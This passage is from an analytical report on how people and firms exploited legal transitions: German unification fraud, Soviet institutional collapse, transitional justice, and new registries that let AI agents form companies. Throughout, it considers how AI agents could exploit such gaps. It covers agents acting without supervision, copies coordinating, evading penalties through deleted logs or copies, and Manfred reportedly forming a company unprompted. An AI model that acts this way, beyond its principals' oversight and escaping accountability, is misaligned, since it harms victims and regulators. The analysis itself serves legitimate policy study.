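ZERV grew to about 400 staff, but it started late. The states signed the agreement in March 1993, more than two years after the rouble system had closed, though a smaller working group had existed since September 1991. Limitation periods were running, and in many large cases prosecutors brought only some of the charges or negotiated the sentence.

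About 5,000 of the nearly 23,000 cases that the responsible Berlin prosecutors handled concerned economic crime connected with unification. According to Karlsch, these led to 124 convictions, only seven of them of former leaders of the ruling party. The suspects were mostly West Germans who had bought or managed East German companies, along with liquidators and auditors. Many investigations may have found no crime, so the low conviction rate doesn't show that most suspects were guilty and escaped conviction.

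The delay also helped people who were convicted. In July 2000 the BGH, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, upheld fraud convictions for rouble conversions in the summer of 1990. But it set aside the prison sentences of six and a half years and four years because the lower court had not properly considered how long the proceedings had taken.

A smaller gap opened in September 1990, when a law gave people whose property East Germany had expropriated the right to reclaim it. Some lawyers bought these claims cheaply from former owners and resold them to the highest bidder. They used no false papers and didn't need to hide what they were doing. Karlsch writes that the Treuhand, the agency privatising East German companies, could do nothing about it until parliament amended the law in March 1991.

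### Officials who no longer expected punishment

The East German frauds depended on a bank that still paid out under an old rule. The political scientist Steven Solnick argues in *Stealing the State* (1998) that the old rules in the Soviet Union failed because people stopped believing that anyone would enforce them.

Soviet officials managed staff and controlled money and buildings that they did not own. They followed orders partly because their superiors could dismiss or prosecute them. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms of the late 1980s gave local officials more freedom and made it harder for their superiors to monitor them. Some began to treat the resources in their care as their own. When they went unpunished, others concluded that the central authorities had lost control and hurried to take their share while there was something left.

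Solnick compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank can fail because depositors expect each other to withdraw. A hierarchy can fail in the same way. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 officials could each take assets worth 10, the penalty is 50, and the centre can punish ten people a year. If only ten officials steal, each is certain to lose 50, which is more than the gain. If all 100 steal, each has a one in ten chance of punishment, so the expected penalty is only 5. The expected penalty equals the gain when 50 officials steal. A change in officials' expectations about each other can therefore make stealing worthwhile, even if the law and the size of the police force stay the same.

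The clearest of Solnick's three case studies is about the Komsomol, the Communist Party's youth league. From 1987 its branches could set up centres for young inventors and other youth enterprises. These had the valuable privilege of turning the credits that state enterprises used to pay each other into cash. Local officials moved the league's money and property into such businesses, and its leaders could not regain control of them. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, later the richest man in Russia, began in business this way. The league dissolved itself in September 1991, three months before the Soviet Union did.

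Solnick also studied military conscription and the system that assigned graduates to their first jobs. Local bodies stopped cooperating in both, although there was less money to take. This strengthens the account, because greed alone would not explain why officials abandoned the draft. It is less convincing as a complete explanation of the Soviet collapse, because three institutions that dealt with young people can't represent the whole state, and nationalism and economic crisis were also weakening the centre. The bank-run argument is most useful for explaining the speed of the collapse.

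In the economic model of the decision to move, the chance of a penalty was fixed. Solnick's account suggests that this chance falls as more people break the rule, at least when enforcers are few. Human officials took months or years to observe each other and draw conclusions. Many copies of one AI agent could reach the same conclusion from the same news at about the same time, without watching anyone go first. This is a forecast based on how copies work, and there is no record of it happening in a legal transition.

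### New states in an old currency

Governments took advantage of the Soviet collapse too. When the republics declared independence, each took over its local branch of the Soviet central bank (Granville, 2016) but kept using the rouble. Each new central bank could lend roubles to companies at home, while the resulting inflation spread to every country that used the currency. A republic with 5% of the rouble area's economy would get all the benefit of its extra lending and bear roughly 5% of the harm from inflation.

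Granville sees the chance to extract this kind of income and postpone painful reform as one attraction of the shared currency. The arrangement broke down gradually, and Russia nearly ended it in July 1993 by withdrawing the old banknotes. Czechoslovakia, which split into two states on 1 January 1993, handled the change much better. The two governments separated their common currency in less than six weeks. Dabrowski calls this the only orderly currency separation among the successor states of the period, without major economic turbulence or disruption to trade.

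The Czech and Slovak governments had an advantage because only two governments had to agree and both had working institutions. Even so, the comparison suggests that limiting the time people have to react can matter more than having a perfect rule. Companies and banks had little time to move money across the new border before the currencies separated.

### Oil income and hidden deposits

Rulers who fear losing office have a reason to put money where a successor can't reach it. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (2017), Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen, David Dreyer Lassen and Elena Paltseva looked for evidence of this in the same kind of banking data that Johannesen and Zucman used to study tax treaties.

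The researchers chose oil because governments control most of the income from it, and because a single country can rarely set the world price. When the price jumps, an oil-producing country receives a windfall that has little to do with its own economic policy. They could then compare changes in offshore deposits between countries with strong and weak checks on their rulers.

Deposits in tax havens rose after an oil windfall only where checks on government were weak. In autocracies, about 15% of the extra oil income appears to have ended up in hidden accounts. Other kinds of income, which governments do not control directly, had very little effect. Hidden deposits also tended to grow in oil-rich autocracies when political events threatened the ruler's position, as one would expect if people were preparing for a change of government.

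The data give totals by country and don't identify account holders, so some of the money may have belonged to private business people who were equally worried about a coup. But business people would also have had reason to hide income from sources other than oil, so the contrast between oil and other income makes officials and their associates the more likely owners.

Unlike Goolsbee's executives, these depositors did not know when, or whether, a coup or uprising would come. They apparently moved money whenever they had it, and moved more when the danger grew. An agent that expected a legal transition at an unknown time might do the same, so the absence of a sudden movement just before a transition would not show that nobody had prepared.

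### What survives when a state ends

When a state breaks up or joins another, some of its obligations survive. The law of state succession determines what happens to some obligations and leaves others to negotiation.

A 1978 convention on treaties lets former colonies start without the treaties their colonial rulers applied to them. When a state breaks up, the convention presumes that the old treaties continue to bind each part. Treaties that fix a border survive in either case. Few states have joined the convention, and new states often settle which treaties still apply by writing to their treaty partners. East Germany's case was different because it joined an existing country. Most of West Germany's treaties then extended to the new territory, and the united government discussed East Germany's own treaties with the other parties.

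The treaties that matter most to someone trying to avoid the law are those on extradition and the exchange of evidence. Until two governments agree that such a treaty still applies between them, either may refuse a request from the other's prosecutors or leave it unanswered.

The rules for dividing debts are even less settled. Under a 1983 convention, successor states would take an equitable share, but too few states have ratified it for it to enter into force. In December 1991 Soviet republics agreed to split the Soviet debt, with 61.34% going to Russia and 16.37% to Ukraine. Russia then offered to take on the others' shares in return for their claims to Soviet assets abroad. Ukraine signed such an agreement but never ratified it, and creditors had to wait to learn who would pay them.

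The Permanent Court of International Justice, a predecessor of today's world court, held in 1923 that private rights do not end when sovereignty changes. Licences have weaker protection than private property because they are permissions from an authority that may no longer exist. Germany's unification treaty kept East German administrative decisions in effect but let officials revoke those that were incompatible with the rule of law. A permit obtained in a state's last weeks can therefore remain valid after the state ends, though its holder can't be sure for how long.

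Local statutes are the most urgent problem for a new state. Without any, it would have no law of contract and no definition of theft on its first day. Its first legislature therefore usually enacts a continuity clause, which keeps the old law in force until someone changes it. The Czech parliament passed one in December 1992, to take effect when Czechoslovakia ceased to exist. When Britain left the EU, it similarly kept most existing EU rules as domestic law.

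A continuity clause can still leave doubt about which law it preserves. East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, kept the laws that had applied there before the United Nations took over in 1999. Everyone took this to mean Indonesian law until July 2003, when the country's Court of Appeal ruled that the occupation had been illegal and that the old law was therefore Portuguese. Judges disagreed about which law applied for the next five months, until Parliament restored the earlier reading by statute in December.

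Old statutes also refer to things that no longer exist. *WWSUVtrAnl I* (1990), an annex to the treaty on German monetary union, provided that "mark" in existing laws, court decisions and contracts would generally mean D-mark. A single sentence is enough to update references to a currency, but replacing the name of an abolished ministry with that of a new one doesn't supply inspectors, files or a list of licence holders. A continuity clause prevents a gap in the text of the law, but the rules may go unenforced until the new authority has staff.

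### Who moved first, and what stopped them

The cases differ in how much warning people had and in what they were able to move:

| Case | Who noticed the gap first | How long it lasted | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax rise | Executives with stock options | About eight weeks | The date from which the new rate applied |
| Brexit relocations | Regulators, soon after the firms | Several years, and partly still open in 2022 | Substance requirements and later supervision |
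| MiCA | Legislators, who created the transition period | Up to 18 months | A fixed end date |
| Transfer roubles | New trading firms | Six months at the D-mark rate | Extra checks, then the end of the system |
| East German property claims | Lawyers | About six months | An amended statute |
| Soviet institutions | Officials inside them | About four years | Nothing before the state collapsed |
| Shared rouble | New central banks | About two years | Russia's withdrawal of old banknotes |

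The regulators kept up only when they had years of notice of the change. In the other cases, the people who acted first already held the option, the permit or the keys to the building. An AI agent would often lack such rights or access. It could read a monetary union treaty on the day it was signed and work out how the treaty would affect an old settlement system, but it would still need a company and a bank willing to pay.

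The rouble deals relied on documents and recently founded firms, both easy to get in 1990, and the bank paid before anyone inspected the goods. A firm that used AI to look for such gaps, or an agent working for an owner, would probably find this kind of case the easiest to exploit. An agent trained to refuse illegal acts should reject fake delivery notes, but it might well accept the re-export of western goods, since the courts ruled on that only years later.

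Fixed dates closed legal gaps most reliably, although people who know a date in advance can rush to act before it. Recovery afterwards was slow and partial even in Germany, which had a functioning legal system, a special police unit and the money to pay for the work. Few seceding regions or revolutionary governments would have those resources.

Solnick's officials are the closest human parallel to an AI agent that pursues a goal no person gave it. The executives and traders acted for themselves or their firms from the start, whereas the officials were supposed to act for a superior and stopped when the superior could no longer check on them. An AI agent could end up in a similar position if a transition dissolved the company that supervised it and nobody took over supervising it. But the officials, like most people, already wanted money and security before the centre weakened, while an agent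 without a goal of its own might just carry on with its last instructions. That could still cause trouble if the law had changed since someone wrote them.

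## Transitional justice: what new governments can undo or punish

Exploiting a legal transition is less profitable if a later government can take back the gains. The economic model of the decision to move used invented values for p, the chance that a later law applies retroactively, and L, the loss if it does. The history of transitional justice gives a better idea of what those values might be. The term covers the trials, amnesties, vetting, truth commissions and restitution that a new regime uses to deal with acts committed under the old one.

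The history of transitional justice is the fullest record of what happens to people who relied on rules that a later government rejects, though most of it concerns killings and torture, which are very different from regulatory arbitrage.

### Which acts of an unlawful government stand

In January 1865, with the Confederacy close to defeat in the American Civil War, the rebel government of Texas agreed to sell 211 US government bonds to two men named White and Chiles in exchange for medicines and cotton cards, brushes used to prepare cotton for spinning. Texas had received the bonds before the war, under a law that required the governor to sign each one before any buyer could use it. The rebel legislature had repealed that requirement.

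George Paschal, a Texan loyal to the Union, warned the US Treasury in 1862 that the rebels would try to sell the bonds, which could be identified by their missing signatures. After the war, the restored state government sued to get the bonds back.

In *Texas v. White* (1869), the U.S. Supreme Court held that secession had no legal effect, so Texas had never left the Union. The rebel government's acts in support of the rebellion were generally void, but those "necessary to peace and good order among citizens", such as acts on marriage, inheritance and the transfer of property, were generally valid. Voiding everything would have put marriages and land titles in doubt. The rebels had sold the bonds to White and Chiles to pay for the war, so Texas could reclaim them, even from later buyers.

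*Texas v. White*, a casebook note from Oxford University Press, describes the dilemma. It seemed wrong to make the United States pay people who had financed a rebellion against it, but if courts could reopen the bond sales, they might also reopen wills and marriage licences. In 1885 the court became more lenient towards buyers by abandoning its rule that anyone who bought the bonds after they became redeemable should have suspected a problem with the seller's title.

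The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for many British territories, was stricter in *Madzimbamuto v. Lardner-Burke*, decided in 1968 and published in the 1969 law reports. Southern Rhodesia, a British colony under white minority rule, had declared independence in November 1965. Daniel Madzimbamuto was already being held without trial under lawful emergency powers. When those powers expired in February 1966, the rebel government kept him in prison under new regulations it had issued itself, and his wife challenged them.

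The Rhodesian judges who first heard the case found the new constitution unlawful but enforced the regulations anyway, because no other government was functioning. The Privy Council reversed this. A week after the declaration of independence, Britain had taken back the power to make laws for Rhodesia, so no rebel law could have any legal effect, however necessary it was for keeping order.

Lord Pearce dissented. He argued that courts should recognise an act of the usurpers if it was reasonably required for the ordinary running of the state, did not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution, and neither directly helped the usurpation nor went against the lawful government's policy. He thought that detaining Madzimbamuto without trial passed this test, even though the test sounds moderate.

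The majority's rule was harsh on people with no part in politics. In 1970 an English judge refused to recognise a Rhodesian divorce because the judge who granted it held office under the rebel constitution. The majority's ruling also had little force inside Rhodesia, where judges stayed in their posts and treated the government as lawful.

A year after that divorce case, the International Court of Justice (1971) took a position closer to *Texas v. White*. South Africa was still governing Namibia although the United Nations had ended its mandate. The court advised that South Africa's official acts there were invalid, except for acts, such as registering births, deaths and marriages, that other states could ignore only "to the detriment of the inhabitants". It also told UN members to avoid economic dealings that might entrench South Africa's hold on the territory.

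Registering a company falls somewhere between a marriage and a war bond. If a baker in a breakaway region registers a shop there, later courts have good reason to recognise the company, because its customers and employees live there. A foreigner who registers a shell company in the same office has a weaker claim, because few inhabitants would suffer if courts ignored it and the registration fee helped to fund the unlawful government. None of the three cases settles this, so anyone who used such a registry to escape another state's rules would be taking a real risk that a court might later decide the company does not legally exist.

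### Punishing what the old law allowed

Cancelling a transaction leaves the people who made it unpunished. To punish them, a new government has to deal with the defence that their conduct was legal at the time.

Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher and former justice minister, took up this problem after the Nazi period in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946), prompted partly by the case of a clerk named Puttfarken. Puttfarken had reported a merchant for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer, and a court had sentenced the merchant to death. After the war, Puttfarken received a life sentence as an accomplice to murder, which implied that the merchant's judges were murderers.

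Under the first part of Radbruch's formula, enacted law normally prevails even when it is unjust, because people need to know what the law is. It gives way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable, and Radbruch admitted that it was impossible to draw a sharper line. Under the second part, a statute whose makers did not even attempt justice, and deliberately betrayed equality, was never law.

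The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1958 that this approach hides a choice, because a court that declares an old statute never to have been law can punish someone without admitting that the punishment is retroactive. Hart preferred an openly retroactive statute, so that everyone could see which principle the legislators had given up and why. Radbruch blamed the doctrine that "a law is a law" for leaving German lawyers defenceless against statutes with criminal content. Morris (2016), in *Accommodating Nazi Tyranny*, objects on historical grounds and criticises Radbruch for excusing judges of the Nazi era.

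German courts used the formula again after 1990. Prosecutors counted 264 people who had died trying to cross the East German border, while one private group counted 938. On 1 December 1984, for example, border guards shot 20-year-old Michael-Horst Schmidt in the back as he climbed the Berlin Wall on a ladder. He bled to death before reaching a hospital two hours later. The guards' superiors congratulated them and regretted only how much ammunition they had used.

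Fritz Streletz, Heinz Kessler and Egon Krenz had sat on East Germany's National Defence Council, whose decisions led to the orders to shoot at the border. German courts sentenced them to between five and a half and seven and a half years in prison. The judges found them guilty of inciting murder under East German criminal law and rejected the defence that the State Borders Act had permitted the shootings. They then sentenced the men under West German law because it was more lenient.

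The three men argued that this was retroactive punishment. East Germany had never prosecuted anyone in their position, and no East German court had read the Borders Act as the new judges did. The men believed that the courts of one state had rewritten the law of another state that no longer existed.

In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the argument that killings at the border had been legal under East German law. It relied mainly on East Germany's own written law. The Borders Act allowed guards to use firearms only against serious crimes and told them to preserve life where possible. One victim, an unarmed 20-year-old with a ladder, had not committed a serious crime under East German law. Since 1968, the criminal code had also barred people who violated human rights from using a statute or an order as a defence. The secret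 orders to "annihilate" people at the border contradicted these laws, so the court held that the practice they created did not count as law.

The court also thought the leaders could have foreseen their convictions, because they themselves had created the gap between the written law and the practice. East Germany's first freely elected parliament had asked for such prosecutions in the summer of 1990, which suggested that a democratic East Germany would have brought them even without unification. The judges did not need to use the exception in the European Convention on Human Rights for acts that were criminal under general principles of law. *Former East German Leaders Take Their Criminal Convictions to the European Court* traces that exception to the atrocities of the Second World War.

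The case of a border guard, *K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), was harder. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the guard's conviction on the same day, but three of the seventeen judges disagreed, according to a case note by Beate Rudolf. A dissent reproduced on Lexploria, a legal research site, argues that a guard could not be held responsible for the contradiction between East Germany's laws and its practice.

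These judgments do little to help a government punish regulatory arbitrage. The East German leaders lost largely because they had broken their own state's written law, whereas arbitrage by definition complies with the letter of the law. Such arbitrage would also rarely be unjust enough to meet Radbruch's standard. In a country that respects the ban on retroactive criminal law, the chance of a later prison sentence for lawful arbitrage is therefore close to zero.

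The law is less clear when a statute forbids something and a new government stops enforcing it without repealing it. *Streletz* suggests that official tolerance doesn't make the conduct lawful. But a firm that trusts a public announcement of non-enforcement is more like the guard than the leaders, because it didn't create the gap between the statute and its enforcement.

### Amnesties that governments grant themselves

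People who expect to lose power sometimes use the law to prevent later prosecutions. A self-amnesty is an amnesty that those in power grant to themselves or their own agents. The leading judgment on self-amnesties is the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of Barrios Altos v. Peru* (2001).

On 3 November 1991, six armed men burst into a party in Barrios Altos, a district of Lima, killed 15 people and wounded four. They belonged to a death squad within the Peruvian army. A judge, Antonia Saquicuray, opened a formal investigation in April 1995, and Congress reacted quickly:

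1. In the early hours of 14 June, without public notice or debate, it passed an amnesty for human rights violations committed since 1980. President Alberto Fujimori signed it immediately.
2. Two days later, Saquicuray refused to apply the amnesty because it violated the constitution and Peru's treaty obligations.
3. Before an appeal court could hear the case, Congress passed a second law that made the amnesty compulsory and barred judges from reviewing it.
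4. On 14 July, the appeal court closed the case and ordered an investigation of Saquicuray.

Fujimori fell from power in November 2000, and three months later the new government accepted responsibility for the killings. The Inter-American Court held in March 2001 that both laws lacked legal effect, in this case and in similar Peruvian ones. In 2009 a Peruvian court sentenced Fujimori to 25 years in prison for the Barrios Altos massacre and other crimes.

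The judgment shows that a legislature can't reliably bind its successors by adding a second legal barrier to the first. The outcome was partly luck, however, because the new government did not defend the amnesty. The judgment also covers only serious human rights violations such as torture, extrajudicial killing and forced disappearance. It would not stop a government from granting a lasting amnesty for tax or licensing offences, as many governments have done.

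Peru has reopened the question even for killings. It published a new amnesty law for soldiers and police on 14 August 2025, and the national ombudsman challenged it a month later (Saavedra, 2026, *Gustavo Gutiérrez Ticse anuncia que pronto se emitirá la sentencia*). All seven judges of the Constitutional Tribunal had voted by 2 December 2026, and striking the law down takes five votes, according to Martinez (2026, *Peru Court Casts All Votes on Amnesty Law*).

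Congress has also tried less direct methods. In July 2026 it added crimes against humanity to the criminal code. According to *Congreso aprueba en segunda votación incorporar los delitos de lesa humanidad* (Yaya, 2026), human rights groups warned that the text contains requirements missing from the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, and that it could help close old cases.

### Stopping the clock

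Limitation periods set a deadline for prosecution, so an offender who expects to outlast them doesn't need an amnesty. They are a problem after a long dictatorship because they may have run out while the offenders' friends controlled the prosecutors. In *Barrios Altos*, the Inter-American Court rejected both limitation periods and amnesties for serious human rights violations.

Other countries have excluded the years when prosecution was impossible from the limitation period. A German statute of 1993 excluded the time from 1949 until unification in October 1990 for crimes that East Germany had left unpunished for political reasons. The Czech parliament did much the same for 1948 to 1989, and its Constitutional Court upheld the law. The court reasoned that a limitation period assumes a state willing to prosecute, so the period had never begun to run for crimes the state protected.

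The Hungarian Constitutional Court reached the opposite conclusion in 1992. It struck down a law that would have revived prosecutions for treason and murder committed since 1944. The court held that once the deadline for prosecution has passed, people must be able to rely on it, even if they benefit unfairly. A planner could not have predicted from the legal principles alone which of these neighbouring countries would allow prosecution after the deadline.

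### Companies that helped the old regime

Corporate complicity in dictatorships and armed conflicts is closer to regulatory arbitrage than death-squad killings are, and companies have mostly escaped punishment for it. In their 2020 book *Transitional Justice and Corporate Accountability from Below*, Leigh Payne, Gabriel Pereira and Laura Bernal-Bermúdez collect attempts around the world to hold companies to account. They find that truth commissions often named companies but that courts seldom convicted anyone. International law put little pressure on business, and companies had the money and political allies to block cases at home.

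The successes were concentrated in Latin America, especially Argentina. The book compares them to Archimedes' lever, which lets a weak person lift a heavy weight. Victims and campaigners pressed for action, and imaginative lawyers and judges found legal ways to take it, often by applying ordinary domestic law in new ways.

One such case concerned Ford's factory near Buenos Aires, where the military kidnapped and tortured 24 workers after the 1976 coup. In December 2018, an Argentine court sentenced two former Ford managers to 10 and 12 years for helping to identify and detain the workers. Both men were in their late eighties or older by then. The company still existed, and some of its former employees were alive to testify.

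The outcome would matter to a firm deciding whether to exploit a transition. Such cases take decades, and a company is a better defendant than a person in one respect, because it can survive that long. But it can also use those decades to defend itself, and Payne and her colleagues found that companies usually succeed.

### Money abroad

New governments have found it much easier to seize assets at home than abroad. In March 2011, two months after President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia, the interim government issued a decree confiscating the property of 114 people from his family and circle. The best-known early recovery from abroad was $28.8 million, which Lebanon returned in 2013 from an account belonging to Ben Ali's wife.

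Switzerland froze assets linked to Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, on 11 February 2011, the day he resigned, and the total reached about 700 million Swiss francs. Money can be frozen on suspicion alone, but returning it normally requires proof that it came from a crime. That proof had to come largely from Egypt, which changed government again in 2013 and later acquitted or settled with several of the suspects. Swiss prosecutors closed their last investigation in 2022 and released about 400 million francs, none of which went to Egypt.

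Freezing the assets quickly did not help in the end, because the state that needed the money was no longer able or willing to prove its case. Moving assets abroad before a government falls therefore protects them, because the new government has to persuade foreign officials as well as its own courts, and has to keep pursuing the case for a decade.

### The Stasi files

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, began destroying its records in November 1989. When the shredders could not keep up, officers tore paper by hand and put it in sacks. On 4 December, citizens in Erfurt occupied the local Stasi office to stop the destruction. Others did the same elsewhere, and crowds entered the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990.

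Most of the Stasi archive survived, including about 111 kilometres of files and roughly 16,000 sacks of torn paper. Prosecutors used the files in trials, public employers used them to vet staff, and from 1992 ordinary people could read what informers had written about them. Archivists have spent decades piecing the torn pages together, mostly by hand. A software project meant to speed this up processed only a small number of sacks.

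Reformers let some of the evidence be destroyed. In February 1990, the Round Table, a forum of old parties and new citizens' groups, agreed to destroy the Stasi's central magnetic tapes because it feared that another secret service might use them. It also let the foreign intelligence branch wind itself up, and the branch destroyed most of its files. Investigators later recovered some of the lost information only because copies existed. The CIA had obtained a microfilmed index of the branch's agents, and in 1998 German archivists decoded a surviving copy of one of its databases.

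The citizens of Erfurt acted about a month after the destruction began and ten months before unification. If they had waited for the new state to pass a law on archives, there would have been much less to preserve.

### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

A retroactive law can be enforced only if the defendant still exists, there is evidence of what they did, and they have something to take. AI developers and large companies that use agents usually meet all three conditions. Civil law can also reach such companies when criminal law can't. The American Superfund law of 1980, for example, made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped before it passed, even if the dumping was legal at the time. A legislature could similarly make developers or owners pay for gains or damage from a transition. Owners who hide behind shell companies are harder to reach, but they are still people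 with something to lose.

Delay weakens the threat even for them. Fujimori was sentenced more than 17 years after the Barrios Altos killings. In the economic model's starting case, an expected penalty of $40,000 kept the firm at home, because moving would have lost it $20,000. If the penalty comes 17 years later and the firm discounts future losses by 5% a year, the expected penalty is worth only about $17,000 today, and the firm gains about $3,000 by moving.

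An agent that pursues a goal no person gave it may not discount the future at all, which would make a distant penalty more effective. But it is much less clear what the penalty would be. If ten copies exist, deleting the one that filed a document leaves nine. A copy made later may have no record of the filing, and a retrained version may share little with the original except its name. The agent may also own nothing, which would make it judgment-proof like Shavell's injurers.

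Evidence could be better or worse than in the human cases. An agent's logs may record every step it took, which no Stasi officer or Ford manager would have done, and the model provider, the cloud company and the bank may each hold a copy. But someone can delete a log in seconds, and companies routinely erase old data to save money or protect privacy, so the records may be gone if a new government takes a month to ask for them.

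Undoing a transaction requires less than punishing whoever made it. Texas recovered its bonds even though the rebel officials had fled, because the missing signature identified each bond. A court could likewise cancel a company registration or reverse a transfer without deciding which copy of an agent had arranged it, as long as the court could trace the filing and still reach the asset.

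## Case reports: new zones and registries for AI-run companies

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, has invited AI agents to register companies there. In 2022 the Honduran Congress repealed the law behind the zone's registry, and in 2024 the country's Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional. Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, is considering a new type of company managed by an AI agent. Two American start-ups offer services that let agents form ordinary companies. Most information about these offers comes from the people making them.

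### A zone with its own law

The Honduran zones grew out of the economist Paul Romer's campaign for charter cities, which are new cities with their own rules inside an existing country. The Charter Cities Institute's *Prospera, ZEDE Legislation and More* describes how Romer fell out with the Honduran government in 2012 and how the Supreme Court struck down the first zone law soon afterwards. The judges who had ruled against the law then lost their posts, though the government said this was over a different case. In 2013 Congress passed a second law, which allowed zones known by their Spanish acronym, ZEDE, to have their own labour law, environmental law, company register and system for settling disputes.

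Próspera opened under this law in 2020. According to the institute's commentary, whose author had worked for Próspera's largest shareholder, companies in regulated industries could follow the rules of Honduras or of any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. They could also propose their own rules for Próspera to approve, or operate without rules and pay triple damages if they lost a lawsuit.

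Próspera in effect offered regulatory arbitrage itself, since a company there could choose a lighter rule without moving again. But triple damages don't deter a company that is what Shavell calls judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Próspera partly addressed this by requiring residents to buy liability insurance.

### Repeal, and a gap of more than two years

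The institute's commentary warned at the launch that Hondurans associated the zones with then-president Juan Orlando Hernández. Xiomara Castro campaigned against the zones and won the presidency in November 2021. In April 2022, Congress voted unanimously to repeal the zone law.

Congress also voted to remove the constitutional provisions allowing such zones. A constitutional amendment in Honduras needs a second vote in the next yearly session, and Congress never held one. The zones therefore still had a basis in the constitution but no longer in statute, and Próspera kept operating. The Supreme Court ended this uncertainty, at least under Honduran law, in September 2024, when it ruled the zones unconstitutional with retroactive effect.

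The National Party, which created the zones, returned to power in January 2026 after its candidate, Nasry Asfura, won the November 2025 presidential election. This may help Próspera in negotiations, but a president can't set aside a Supreme Court ruling. Congress could pass a third zone law, as it passed a second after the 2012 ruling, but the court could strike that down too.

### What the stability guarantees were worth

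The founders of Próspera knew that a later government might turn against it, so they relied on several guarantees. Under the 2013 law, people who had invested in a zone would be grandfathered if Congress repealed the law, keeping their rights for at least ten years. Próspera claims fifty years of protection under an investment treaty between Honduras and Kuwait, whose terms it says American investors can also invoke. A trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic lets American investors take Honduras to international arbitration.

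Próspera also signs a contract with each resident. The contract didn't stop Congress, but it does protect residents from Próspera, which, according to the Charter Cities Institute, can't change the terms without exposing itself to legal liability.

The ten-year promise proved weak because it was part of the law that Congress repealed and the Supreme Court struck down. An investor who in 2020 expected decades of lighter rules would have seen the repeal about two years later and the ruling about four years later.

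The trade agreement has been more useful. In December 2022 Próspera's American parent company and its affiliates claimed almost $10.8 billion from Honduras, roughly two-thirds of the government's annual budget, at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but a state can't end a pending case by leaving. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the investors should have gone to Honduran courts first, so the claim could proceed. The tribunal had not yet decided whether Honduras owed anything.

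Even if the investors win, a tribunal can only award them money, and can't make a Honduran court recognise a company registered in the zone. The treaty also covers only investors from particular countries, so a company with no owner would have nobody to bring a claim. In the economic model of the decision to move, such guarantees reduce some investors' losses when the law changes, but they don't make the lighter rule last longer.

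### Próspera's offer to AI agents

Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents* offers agents "legal personality, not personhood". Lawyers normally use "legal personality" to mean the ability to hold rights and duties in one's own name, which every company has. Próspera explains its offer more narrowly, saying that the agent gets no rights as a person and acts through a company that Próspera has registered.

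An agent can form a company from start to finish through Próspera's public API, which lets software send requests to the registry. Formation is the only step open to agents so far, but Próspera says more will follow.

Próspera says it applies the same framework to agents as to human customers, including checks on identity, sanctions and beneficial ownership, and an audit trail. The ownership check matters most here, because it should accept agents that work for an owner and reject those that have none. How well the check works depends on whether anyone verifies the answers, and the field experiment with shell companies gives some reason to doubt that anyone does. Próspera doesn't say what would happen if an owner passed the check and later lost control of the agent.

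The page promises "a real document, a real registry, real legal standing". The legal standing is doubtful, because under the internal affairs doctrine a foreign court would look to Honduran law, and the Honduran Supreme Court has ruled that the zone law was void from the start. As with the registries of unlawful governments, a company formed by software on another continent would have a weaker claim to recognition than a local business.

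The risk that a court will declare the company invalid in three years may matter little to an agent that needs it for only three months, to sign a contract and receive a payment. A bank or supplier that checked the registry's legal position might refuse to deal with the company, but many would probably check only that the certificate was genuine.

### Manfred, the agent that formed an Ohio company

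On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company called Aineko LLC in Ohio. According to JBizNews, ClawBank said the agent had done this without any direct instruction. The same day, the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk quoted ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, as saying that "to the company's knowledge" no agent had done this before. His statement also appears in Griffin (2026), *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*.

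ClawBank, the project that built Manfred, says the agent also obtained a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a bank account with federal deposit insurance, and a cryptocurrency wallet. ClawBank announced at the same time that other agents could now form companies through its service, so its account of an agent acting on its own also served as advertising.

"Autonomously" can mean that an agent filled in the forms, decided that it needed a company, chose where to register it, or ended up with nobody in charge of it. The reports support the claim that the agent filled in the forms, and ClawBank's statement suggests that it decided it needed a company.

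The paperwork makes the last very unlikely. Claw Times, an anonymous website, says that no human ever told Manfred what to do next and that the agent applied for the tax number on the IRS's usual form. On that form, a private company must name an individual with a taxpayer number as its responsible party. An Ohio company also needs a statutory agent, a person or business with an address in the state that accepts legal papers. Manfred could have entered a person's name and number, but it could not lawfully have used its own. Griffin also notes that a human developer is behind ClawBank and that American law still ties ownership and liability to people or registered entities.

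It is unclear whether Manfred chose Ohio. Claw Times places Conder's own software firm in Kent, Ohio, so the company seems to have registered in its developer's home state, as small businesses often do. There is no sign that anyone compared different states' laws.

### Meow and the company for every agent

Meow, a financial technology company, offers a similar service with fewer claims about autonomy. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced on 28 May that a customer's agent could form a company in any US state, open a bank account and obtain a payment card in one conversation. By default, the agent can't move money on its own. The customer chooses which kinds of payment it may make and sets limits on them, and Meow logs the agent's actions alongside those of humans.

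Here the agent acts for its owner, who remains easy to identify. Meow may still matter more for regulatory arbitrage than Manfred does, because it offers the same service to any customer. But it makes only part of a move easier, because a new company doesn't come with the old one's customers, staff or licences.

Arvanaghi suggests that every new product or agent could have its own company and bank account, so that "the blast radius stays small". Limited liability has always let businesses separate their risks like this. But if an owner divides $100,000 equally among ten companies and one of them causes $80,000 of harm, the victim can ordinarily recover only $10,000. A single company with all the money could pay in full. A court can sometimes make owners pay when they abuse the corporate form, but the victim would have to sue and prove the abuse. Cheap company formation could therefore worsen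 Shavell's judgment-proof problem even if every agent had an honest, identifiable owner.

### Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

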